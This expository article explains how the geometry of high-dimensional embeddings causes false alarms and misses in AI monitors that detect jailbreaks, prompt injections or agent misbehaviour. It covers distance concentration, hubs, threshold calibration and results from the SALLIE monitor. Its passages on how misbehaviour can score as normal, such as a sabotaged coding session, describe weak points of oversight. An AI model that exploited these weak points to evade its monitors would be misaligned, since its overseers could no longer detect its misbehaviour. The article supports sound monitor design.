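# How the geometry of embeddings creates false signals in AI monitors

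## How monitors score behaviour with embeddings

An AI monitor watches an AI system and raises an alarm when the system seems to misbehave or someone seems to be pushing it to misbehave. Many monitors are language models that read a transcript and give a verdict. Others turn a prompt, an output or the system's internal state into a list of numbers, called an embedding, treat it as a point in space, and measure how far it lies from examples of normal behaviour. This method is attractive for detecting new kinds of failure because nobody has to describe the misbehaviour in advance. But in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, distances between points become similar, a few points become neighbours of almost all the others, and vectors cluster around a few directions. Any of these effects can make a harmless case look alarming or a harmful one look ordinary.

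### From a text to a vector

An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text, an image or an action log. Training pushes inputs with similar meaning or use towards similar vectors, so a complaint about a late parcel should be closer to a refund request than to a recipe. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compares models whose vectors range from 300 numbers for GloVe, an older method based on word statistics, to 4,096 for language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

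A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. A monitor usually needs one vector for the whole text, so it pools the token vectors, either by averaging them or by keeping only the last one. Xiao and Fan found that the last token's vector beat both plain and weighted averages in most of their comparisons.

The vector can come from an encoder separate from the monitored system. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for monitoring AI agents in which a language model summarizes the agent's actions and an encoder embeds the summaries. The monitor can instead use the monitored model's activations, the internal vectors the model computes while producing an answer. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) use activations to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around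 a model's safety training. They train a small module to split the activations into one vector for what a prompt asks and another for how it frames the request, then run an anomaly detector on the framing vector.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent and has stored embeddings of 10,000 ordinary sessions as a reference set. When a new session, the query, arrives, the monitor encodes it with the same model, compares its vector with the stored ones, computes an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang et al., 2025) expresses these steps as $z = \phi(x)$ for the encoding, $s = g(z)$ for the score and $s \geq \tau$ for the alarm. This process reduces a session of perhaps several thousand words to the single number $s$.

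### The basic scores

Let $q$ be the query's vector and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the reference vectors, each with $d$ coordinates. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\lVert q - x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (q_j - x_j)^2}.$$

The cheapest anomaly score is the Euclidean distance from the query to the centroid $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, the average of the reference vectors. Many monitors use cosine similarity instead, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

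$$\cos(q, \mu) = \frac{q \cdot \mu}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so $1 - \cos(q,\mu)$ serves as an anomaly score. If an encoder gives every vector length one, this score ranks queries in the same order as their distance from $\mu$, because the squared distance from $q$ to $\mu$ is then $1 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert\cos(q,\mu)$.

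A centroid describes a single cloud of points well and several separate clouds badly. The k-nearest-neighbour score avoids the centroid. It is the distance from the query to its $k$-th closest reference vector,

$$s_k(q) = \lVert q - x_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th entry after sorting the reference set by distance from $q$. Some implementations take the mean distance to the $k$ closest vectors.

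A small example shows how far these scores can disagree. Take four reference points in two groups, $(4,1)$ and $(6,1)$ for one kind of ordinary work, $(1,4)$ and $(1,6)$ for another. The centroid is $(3,3)$. Now score three queries, with $k = 2$:

| Query | Euclidean distance to centroid | 1 − cosine similarity to centroid | Distance to 2nd nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
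| B = (5, 2) | 2.24 | 0.08 | 1.41 |
| C = (9, 9) | 8.49 | 0 | 8.54 |

Query A sits on the centroid, so it is perfectly normal by both centroid scores, although it resembles neither kind of work. By the nearest-neighbour score, it is more anomalous than B, which lies beside the first group. Query C is far from everything but in the same direction as the centroid, so its cosine similarity score is the same as A's. The most anomalous query is B by cosine similarity and C by the other two scores.

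A single cut-off on the nearest-neighbour score can fail when some regions of the reference set are denser than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. If the points in the loose cluster are further from one another than the stray is from the tight cluster, any distance cut-off that flags the stray also flags the loose cluster. A monitor's reference set may well look like this, with templated requests packed closely together and open-ended conversations spread out.

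Their remedy, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Write $\text{dist}_k(o)$ for the distance from a point $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from $p$ to $o$ is

$$r_k(p, o) = \max\{\text{dist}_k(o),\ \lVert p - o \rVert\},$$

which smooths out chance differences among points that are already close to $o$. The local density of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance to the set $N_k(p)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and the local outlier factor is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to its own:

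$$\rho_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} r_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(p)}.$$

A factor near 1 means that the points around $p$ are about as dense as those around its neighbours, and a larger factor means that $p$ is locally isolated. Breunig and colleagues prove that the factor is close to 1 for any point deep inside a cluster, however dense the cluster is. For instance, if reachability distances within the cluster differ by at most 10 per cent, the factor lies between 0.91 and 1.10.

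*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from all of a model's layers using Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the mean after dividing the difference in each direction by the spread of the reference data in that direction.

### Error rates and thresholds

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of misbehaving cases that it fails to flag. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these two rates to grade 22 language models acting as monitors, and finds that models with fewer misses tend to raise more false alarms. For a fixed anomaly score, this trade-off follows directly from the threshold, because lowering it can add both correct and false alarms but can't remove any.

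AUROC measures the quality of a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC uses only the order of the scores, a useless monitor can still have a high one. If one normal case in a hundred scores higher than every misbehaving case and the other ninety-nine score lower than all of them, AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent lies above every misbehaving case, so the monitor catches nothing. A lower threshold may produce too many false alarms to review. If 100 sessions in a million involve misbehaviour, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 10,000 false alarms.

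People who build a monitor usually have many normal cases and few or no examples of misbehaviour, so they set the threshold from normal cases alone. They must keep these cases out of the reference set, because a stored vector's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero, and a threshold based on such scores would be far too low for new cases. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the value that only 1 per cent of the held-out scores exceed.

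Conformal inference makes this rule exact. Given anomaly scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of held-out normal cases, the conformal p-value of a query is

$$p(q) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(q)\}}{n + 1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $p(q) \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate its builders will tolerate. If the query is normal and comes from the same distribution as the held-out cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among them, and so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. With 999 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.01$, an alarm requires that at most nine of them score as high as the query. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which means that a target of one false alarm in a thousand needs at least 999 held-out cases.

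The argument is general because it assumes nothing about the encoder or the score, but for the same reason the guarantee doesn't limit misses. A random score would also meet the guarantee, and it would miss a share $1-\alpha$ of all misbehaviour.

Bates, Candès and colleagues stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. A company has one such set, and if the draw is unlucky, its false-alarm rate stays above target for as long as it keeps the threshold. In the example with 999 cases, the actual rate varies around 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across draws. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, but these sometimes detect fewer outliers. They also warn against naively pooling conformal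 p-values with Fisher's method, which combines p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outlier. The method assumes that the p-values are independent, and conformal p-values that share a held-out set are not. With three times as many queries as held-out cases, a nominal 5 per cent error rate becomes 20.5 per cent.

If a few misbehaving cases slip into the held-out set, they usually score high and push the threshold up. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) documents that the false-alarm rate then falls well below target and the detector catches fewer real outliers. The effect can reverse when outliers score lower than normal cases, and false alarms may then exceed the target.

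### A working example: SALLIE

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a monitor, built at the software company Intuit, that combines these pieces. The monitor screens inputs to small open models that accept both text and images. It checks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an image.

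SALLIE runs the input through the model once, before the model generates any output, and takes the last token's vector from each layer in a chosen range. At each layer, it finds the $k$ nearest stored vectors by cosine similarity and records what fraction of them came from attacks. It then averages these fractions across the layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. The stored vectors come from roughly 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. SALLIE uses the labels of the nearest examples, whereas a pure anomaly detector measures distance from normal cases, but both depend on which vectors lie close together.

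Azov and colleagues chose each threshold to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1 per cent of normal validation cases. On separate test data, the versions with settings tuned to each model gave these results:

| Model and input | Normal cases flagged | False-alarm rate | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 36 of 600 | 0.060 | 212 of 913 | 0.232 |
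| Gemma-3, images | 0 of 460 | 0.000 | 189 of 646 | 0.293 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 3 of 600 | 0.005 | 313 of 913 | 0.343 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 49 of 460 | 0.107 | 0 of 646 | 0.000 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 1 of 600 | 0.002 | 549 of 913 | 0.601 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0 of 460 | 0.000 | 464 of 646 | 0.718 |

The false-alarm rate was sixty times the target for Gemma-3 on text and over a hundred times the target for Phi-3.5 on images. Azov and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the target as a rule for choosing settings, not a guarantee about new data. A likely cause is that nearly all the benign validation texts were questions from one multiple-choice knowledge test, while the benign test texts were reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. Gemma-3's false alarms came almost entirely from the reading-comprehension questions and general instructions. Phi-3.5's threshold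 on images was also very low, at 0.06, so about six malicious neighbours out of 88 (eleven at each of eight layers) were enough to trigger an alarm.

The Phi-3.5 results also show that a monitor with good scores can perform badly if its threshold is wrong. In a second configuration, Azov and colleagues used the same number of neighbours, vector compression and layer range for every model. With a shared threshold of 0.90, the image monitor for Phi-3.5 reached an F1 of only 0.50 (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks caught). A threshold of 0.682, tuned to Phi-3.5, raised F1 to 0.99, with no false alarms among 460 normal images and 16 misses among 646 attacks. The scores were the same in both cases. Their AUROC was at least 0.975, because 630 attacks scored higher than every normal image, but the F1 of 0.50 implies that the higher threshold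 missed about two thirds of the attacks.

### Why simple detectors are common

Nearest-neighbour scoring is simpler than a trained neural network, but it is hard to beat on good embeddings. Xiao and Fan paired ten detectors with 33 embeddings on each of twelve text datasets. Detectors based on deep learning had no advantage over older, simpler ones when the vectors came from large language models, presumably because the language model had already extracted the useful features. With the best embedding for each dataset, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest average AUROC, 0.907, compared with 0.895 for an autoencoder, a network that scores a vector by its reconstruction error.

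That ranking, which uses the best embedding, slightly overstates how well nearest neighbours performs. The average scores over all the embeddings were 0.789 for the autoencoder, 0.783 for the local outlier factor and 0.777 for nearest neighbours. Picking the best embedding requires labelled anomalies, which the builder of a monitor often lacks.

Cao and colleagues tested eight detectors on eight embedding models and six datasets in which about 3 per cent of the texts were anomalies. With default settings, nearest neighbours and a related method that covers the data with spheres were the most robust. The benchmark included only methods that work on embeddings because they are modular and efficient, advantages that also apply to monitoring. A team can replace the encoder without redesigning the detector, and can extend a nearest-neighbour monitor to a new kind of normal work by storing more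 vectors, without retraining.

How well detection works depends heavily on what the anomalies are. Many combinations in *TAD-Bench* exceeded an AUROC of 0.8 on spam, which tends to contain odd spellings, links and repeated phrases. They rarely exceeded 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language, because those texts were scattered among the normal ones and telling them apart often took context that the text did not contain. Detecting an AI agent that misbehaves while using the vocabulary of its ordinary work would be more like detecting hate speech than detecting spam.

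### Spurious separation and misbehaviour scored as normal

Spurious separation is a gap between the scores of two groups that comes from something other than misbehaviour. It could easily arise with SALLIE's vectors. When Azov and colleagues projected them onto two dimensions, text and images occupied different regions in all three models. If a test took its normal cases from text and its attacks from images, almost any distance score would have a high AUROC, but only because it separated images from text. Differences in length, language, topic and formatting can have the same effect and are harder to notice.

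The opposite error is scoring misbehaviour as normal. This happens when a misbehaving case lands close to the reference examples, or in a region where the score is low for some unrelated reason, and no threshold can then catch it without also flagging normal cases. *TAD-Bench* reports an example with spam text messages. With the largest of OpenAI's embedding models, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.17, far worse than guessing, meaning that in 83 per cent of pairs the legitimate message looked more anomalous than the spam. This is probably because Cao and colleagues left the spam in the data they compared each message with. Spam forms compact clusters in these embeddings, so a spam message has other spam close by, while legitimate messages are more varied and have more distant neighbours. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.83, but a builder without labelled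 spam would not know to do this.

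## Distance concentration

A monitor that scores queries by distance depends on some stored examples being clearly closer to the query than others. In a space with many dimensions, that difference can shrink until the nearest stored example is almost as far away as the farthest. This effect, called distance concentration, hides some deviations from normal behaviour and makes others easier to see.

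### The theorem and its condition

The standard result comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999). They take a query and a fixed number of reference vectors, all independent of one another, and let the dimension $d$ grow. Let $D$ be the distance from the query to a random reference vector, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances to the nearest and farthest. If, for some constant $p > 0$,

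$$\lim_{d \to \infty} \operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D^p}{\mathbb{E}[D^p]}\right) = 0,$$

then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

$$\lim_{d \to \infty} P\left[D_{\max} \leq (1+\varepsilon)\, D_{\min}\right] = 1.$$

The condition requires the spread of the distances to become negligible compared with their average. The proof uses the ratio $D^p/\mathbb{E}[D^p]$, which has mean 1. If its variance shrinks to zero, the ratio is almost certain to be close to 1. Because the number of reference vectors is fixed, all their ratios are then close to 1 at once, including the smallest and the largest.

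Relative contrast measures how far this process has gone:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}.$$

A relative contrast of 1 means the farthest reference vector is twice as far as the nearest. Relative contrast tends to zero under the theorem's condition.

Independent coordinates meet the condition because a squared distance is a sum of $d$ squared differences, one for each coordinate. Suppose each has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum has mean $d\mu$, but its standard deviation is only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because large differences in some coordinates offset small ones in others. Taking the square root gives the distance itself, and, as Lopez Fune (2026) derives in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*,

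$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } D}{\text{mean of } D} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{d}}.$$

The average distance grows like $\sqrt{d}$ while the spread stays about the same. Cosine similarity concentrates too. For independent vectors whose coordinates average zero, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 when $d = 768$.

The theorem doesn't require independent coordinates. Beyer and colleagues show that its condition holds for a family of vectors in which every coordinate is correlated with every other and each has a higher variance than the one before. The condition fails when all the coordinates of each vector are equal, because the points then lie on a line and extra coordinates only scale all the distances between them by the same factor.

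To measure how quickly contrast disappears, they simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates. In one dimension, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far from a query as the nearest. In 10 dimensions this ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in 20 it was only 4. The ratio fell in almost the same way for the correlated vectors. Points on a two-dimensional plane kept their contrast, however many coordinates described them.

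### An example with 768 coordinates

Many text encoders produce vectors with 768 coordinates. Suppose that, for normal inputs, an encoder's coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The squared difference between two vectors in one coordinate has mean 2 and variance 8, so the squared distance has mean 1,536 and standard deviation 78. The distance is therefore about 39.2, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 10,000 reference vectors, a typical query would have its nearest neighbour at about 36 and its farthest at about 42.5, a relative contrast below 0.2. In two dimensions, the same calculation gives a relative contrast in the hundreds.

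Now suppose that a monitor scores a query $q$ by its average squared distance to many reference vectors. The cross terms average out, which leaves

$$s(q) \approx \lVert q \rVert^2 + 768.$$

For normal queries, this score has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of 39. All of that variation comes from the query's length, the sum of 768 small fluctuations unrelated to misbehaviour.

Suppose one kind of misbehaviour shifts a single coordinate by 5 standard deviations. Normal queries deviate that much in a given coordinate less than once in a million cases, so a monitor watching that coordinate would easily detect the shift. But the shift adds only $5^2 = 25$ to the average score, which is less than one standard deviation of the score. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor flags about 5 per cent of these cases. Another kind of misbehaviour might shift every coordinate by 0.5 standard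 deviations. No single coordinate would look unusual, but the average score would rise by $768 \times 0.5^2 = 192$, and the monitor would flag about 98 per cent of cases.

The contrast grows with dimension. A shift of fixed size in one coordinate competes with noise that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the effect of a shift in every coordinate grows like $d$. The table gives the average rise in the score, in standard deviations of the normal scores:

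| Number of coordinates | Shift of 5 in one coordinate | Shift of 0.5 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 768 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

The same arithmetic makes harmless changes look alarming. A new document format or a different language could easily move many coordinates a little. If such a change raised the variance of every coordinate by 10 per cent, the average score would rise by 77, and the false-alarm rate would go from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. If a test drew its misbehaving cases from the new format and its normal cases from the old one, this rise would create a spurious separation between the two groups, caused by the format rather than the misbehaviour.

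Checking each coordinate separately can catch narrow shifts, but the limit must be strict because, with so many coordinates, most normal queries are extreme in at least one. With 1,000 independent coordinates and a limit of 3 standard deviations, only 6.7 per cent of normal points stay within the limit on every coordinate. In the 768-coordinate example, a limit of about 4.4 standard deviations keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and catches roughly three quarters of the narrow shifts. This works only because the misbehaviour lines up with a coordinate. There is no general reason to expect an encoder to give each kind of misbehaviour its own coordinate, and a shift of the same length spread evenly over all 768 would move each by only 0.18 standard deviations.

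### Concentration is not the main problem

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, object to using "curse of dimensionality" for several distinct difficulties, including concentration, irrelevant attributes and the amount of computation required. In a companion tutorial, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), they argue that concentration itself is not the main obstacle. The theorem describes points that all come from the same distribution, whereas an outlier comes from a different one. Each attribute in which the outlier differs adds evidence, and the rest add only noise.

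Their simulations show both effects. Schubert (2013), in *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, describes a version with 10,000 points in up to 1,000 dimensions. The coordinates were independent and followed either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or a standard normal distribution. With no outlier in the data, the results followed the theorem. As the number of dimensions grew, pairwise distances varied less relative to their size, the spread of distances to the 50th nearest neighbour shrank, and local outlier factors approached 1.

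Schubert then added one outlier, at 0.9 in every coordinate of the uniform data or at 2 standard deviations in every coordinate of the normal data. Neither value is unusual in a single coordinate, so no method could have singled the point out in one dimension, but it became obvious as dimension grew. At 1,000 dimensions, even the closest ordinary point was farther from the outlier than any two ordinary points were from each other. In the normal data, two ordinary points are about 45 apart on average, and an ordinary point and the outlier are about 71 apart. Both distances vary by only about 1, and this concentration helps detection by keeping the two groups of distances from overlapping. The nearest-neighbour score and the local outlier factor both ranked the outlier far above the most extreme ordinary point.

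In another simulation, Schubert fixed the number of dimensions at 100 and varied how many were relevant. In the irrelevant dimensions, the outlier took random values like any other point. Irrelevant dimensions can hide an outlier completely. For the average squared distance used above, with normally distributed data, each relevant dimension adds about 3 to the outlier's score, while the highest score among 10,000 ordinary points is about 60 above the mean. The outlier needs roughly 20 relevant dimensions out of 100 to stand out from all the ordinary points. Schubert concludes that the difficulty is roughly a matter of signal and noise, and that high dimension alone does not make a problem hard.

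*DOD* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. It scores each point by comparing its list of distances to all other points with the typical list. The paper proves that, as dimension grows, the probability that every outlier scores above every ordinary point tends to 1. The proof assumes that coordinates are only weakly dependent. It also requires either that the squared difference between the two groups' means, averaged over coordinates, does not shrink to zero, or that their average variances remain different. A shift of 5 in one coordinate does not meet this requirement, because it adds only $25/d$ to the average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the score separates two populations that differ broadly, even if the difference is a harmless change in variance.

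### Rankings and thresholds

Concentration can leave the order of the scores useful even when their values are almost identical. Zimek and colleagues note that outlier rankings are often good even when it is virtually impossible to choose a cut-off from the scores. In the 768-coordinate example, raising the threshold by just 5 per cent, from 1,550 to 1,630, cuts the share of normal queries flagged from more than a third to about 1 per cent. Distances in spaces of different dimension are not comparable, so a threshold chosen for one encoder can't be reused for an encoder with a different dimension.

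This difficulty is less serious when a monitor's builders have held-out normal cases. Conformal p-values and AUROC use only the order of the scores, so squeezing the scores into a narrow band changes neither. The monitor can still fail if the normal data change after calibration, because a small relative shift in the scores can then push a large share of harmless queries over the threshold.

Angiulli (2019) proves in *CFOF* that an outlier score called the Concentration Free Outlier Factor keeps its spread in Euclidean space at any dimension. This makes scores easier to read and thresholds easier to choose, but it isn't evidence of better detection, because stretching scores widens their spread without changing their order.

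### Why real embeddings concentrate less

The coordinates of a real embedding are not independent, and some vary much more than others. Concentration depends on how many directions the data really use, which is the idea behind intrinsic dimension. Schubert gives the simplest case, a dataset with two identical coordinates. Every distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance along one coordinate, so the second coordinate changes the scale but not the relative contrast.

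Uneven variance has a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues give an example with independent normal coordinates whose variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The theorem still applies, but convergence is very slow. At 768 dimensions, distances vary by about 13 per cent of their average, compared with 2.6 per cent when the variances are equal. About 32 coordinates with equal variance would give the same 13 per cent spread. Whitening, which gives every direction equal variance, removes this extra spread and can also make existing thresholds unreliable.

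Beyer and colleagues' experiment with real images also shows more contrast than independent coordinates would. They described about 13,500 images by 256-number colour histograms, which they compressed to 64 dimensions. At least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour for only 15 per cent of queries. With 64 independent uniform coordinates, the median distance would be only about 1.4 times the nearest, so this would be true of practically every query. The researchers still considered the contrast low compared with two or three dimensions, and cautioned that distance between colour histograms is only a rough guide to whether images are alike.

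Intrinsic dimension can also vary within one dataset. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, estimate it locally, from how quickly a ball around a point fills up as its radius grows. If a ball of radius $r_1$ holds $V_1$ points and a larger one of radius $r_2$ holds $V_2$, the local dimension is about

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

Doubling the radius multiplies the number of points by 4 in a two-dimensional region and by 1,024 in a ten-dimensional one, so the same difference in distance can imply very different changes in density. If a query's $k$-th neighbour is 10 per cent farther away than is usual for the points around it, the density at the query is lower by a factor of about 1.2 in two dimensions and about 117 in fifty.

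Nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor do not account for differences in local dimension. Anderberg and colleagues derive a score that does, by raising the ratio of distances to the power of the local dimension. On more than 800 synthetic and real datasets, it significantly outperformed both methods, particularly where local dimension varied a lot. A reference set that mixes templated requests with open-ended conversations could well vary in both local dimension and density.

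Clusters also preserve contrast. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1999), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, extend the theorem to data from several normal distributions. As the dimension grows, the distances from a query to the points in any one cluster still converge to a single value, but that value can differ between clusters. If squared distances to every other cluster exceed those within the query's own cluster by a constant factor greater than 1, the nearest neighbour almost certainly comes from the query's own cluster once the dimension is high enough.

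Their simulations used ten clusters with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. When the centres were $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart, squared distances between clusters were on average 1.5 times those within them. In every test from 10 to 500 dimensions, searching a single cluster was enough to find a query's two nearest neighbours. When the centres stayed $2\sigma$ apart regardless of the number of dimensions, this ratio shrank as dimensions were added, and the search had to cover a growing share of the data. At 70 dimensions, squared distances between clusters were on average less than 3 per cent larger than those within them.

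So a monitor may easily distinguish a coding session from a conversation about cooking but fail to distinguish a sabotaged coding session from an honest one. The two coding sessions probably belong to the same cluster, where distances still concentrate. Beyer and colleagues add that the same problem arises for a query outside all the clusters, because its distances to them can become almost equal.

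### Simulations of unstable retrieval

Small differences between distances can also make the list of nearest neighbours unstable. Lopez Fune studied this in 2026 for retrieval systems, which find the stored passages closest to a question and pass them to a language model. The experiments used 500 random vectors with 2 to 10,000 coordinates, drawn from seven distributions: normal, uniform, Poisson, beta, lognormal, Student's t and a sparse distribution of mostly zeros. Lopez Fune analysed the vectors as generated and after rescaling each coordinate to mean zero and variance one.

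After rescaling, the choice of distribution made little difference. The relative spread of distances and the standard deviation of cosine similarity both fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and beyond about 100 dimensions cosine similarity behaved almost identically for all seven distributions. As dimension grew, the gap in similarity between the best match and its competitors narrowed steadily. When Lopez Fune perturbed the vectors slightly, the lists of nearest neighbours before and after overlapped less in higher dimensions, and the top match changed more often. Success in a simplified retrieval task also fell, and a few vectors became hubs that appeared in many neighbour lists.

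How much this matters to a monitor depends on how it computes its score. If two reference vectors are almost equally far from a query, replacing one with the other as a neighbour barely changes a nearest-neighbour distance, but it can change a score that depends on the neighbours' labels, such as SALLIE's.

The simulations isolate the effect of dimension, so they can't show how large the effect is in a working system. Random vectors have no topics or clusters, and when all stored points are equally unrelated to a query, replacing one neighbour with another loses little. Lopez Fune acknowledges that the structure of real embeddings may strengthen or weaken the effects, but also describes the loss of discrimination as intrinsic to high-dimensional representations. Bennett and colleagues found that with well-separated clusters, neighbours stayed in the right group at 500 dimensions, which is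 evidence against so general a claim.

Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the nearest distance with the average distance for a sample of typical queries. For a monitor, this comparison would show how closely its vectors resemble the simulated ones, but not whether the remaining differences in distance are related to misbehaviour.

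## Hubs and antihubs: how they arise and how they are measured

When distances concentrate, many reference vectors are almost equally far from a query, so small differences in distance can decide which of them become its nearest neighbours. Some vectors are slightly closer than the rest to a large share of queries. These vectors become hubs, which appear in many neighbour lists, while antihubs appear in few or none.

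### Counting neighbours

Take $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each. The k-occurrence of a point $x$ is the number of other points that have $x$ on their list:

$$N_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{i,k}(x), \qquad p_{i,k}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each of the $n$ lists has exactly $k$ places, so the counts add up to $nk$ and their average is always $k$. A hub can gain places only if other points lose them.

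The relation "nearest neighbour of" is not always mutual. For example, suppose five points lie in a plane: $O$ at $(0,0)$, $A$ at $(1,0)$, $B$ at $(0,1.1)$, $C$ at $(-1.2,0)$ and $D$ at $(0,-1.3)$. $O$ is the nearest neighbour of the other four points, but its own nearest neighbour is $A$. With $k=1$, the k-occurrences are 4 for $O$, 1 for $A$ and 0 for the other three.

*Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), a paper on nearest-neighbour search, notes that researchers most often detect hubs by the skewness of these counts,

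$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N_k - \mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few counts are far above the rest. For the five points it is 1.29.

Geometry limits how many points can share the same nearest neighbour. The maximum is 2 on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space. It then grows exponentially with dimension, which makes very large hubs possible but doesn't explain why they appear.

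### Why central points become hubs

The standard explanation comes from Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*. They drew 10,000 random points with independent coordinates, found each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and repeated this in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions. The table gives the skewness of $N_5$ and, for the normal data, its rank correlation with distance from the mean of the data:

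| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data | Correlation with distance from the mean, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 | −0.87 |

Hubs are points that appear among the nearest neighbors of unusually many other points. In 20 or more dimensions, they are the points closest to the mean, whereas in three dimensions a point's position has almost no relation to how often it appears as a neighbor.

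For standard normal data in $d$ dimensions, the distance from a point to the centre averages about $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 whenever $d$ is large. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, and a point two standard deviations closer is at about 8.6. Nearly all the points lie in a thin shell, but the shell has some thickness, so some points are always more central than others.

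A central point is closer to everything else. As in the 768-coordinate example, the average squared distance from a fixed point $x$ to a random point $y$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2 + d$. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, describe the same effect with Pythagoras' theorem. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 \approx \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2.$$

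The $\lVert y \rVert^2$ term is the same for every possible neighbour $x$ of $y$, so the points with small $\lVert x \rVert^2$ tend to rank as nearer neighbours.

This advantage grows with dimension. Radovanović and colleagues compare a point at the typical distance from the centre with one that is two standard deviations closer to the centre. In three dimensions, the second point is closer to other points by 0.59 on average. In 100 dimensions, the difference is 0.96, and it approaches 1 as dimension increases. The standard deviation of the distances from the typical point barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.87, so the advantage rises from 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. Radovanović and colleagues prove that the difference keeps growing once the dimension is high enough, and their simulations suggest that this threshold is low.

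An advantage of about one standard deviation can produce a skewness of 19 because, with 10,000 points and $k=5$, only the closest 0.05 per cent of points get onto each list, and a modest shift in average distance greatly changes the chance of being that close. In the limit of infinite dimension, a point at the typical distance from the centre appears in 0.3 lists on average, and a point two standard deviations closer appears in about 45. The most central of the 10,000 is likely to be about 3.7 standard deviations closer and to appear in nearly 800. This can't happen in three dimensions, because a query's nearest neighbours all lie in a small region around it, and being central doesn't help a point outside that region get onto the list.

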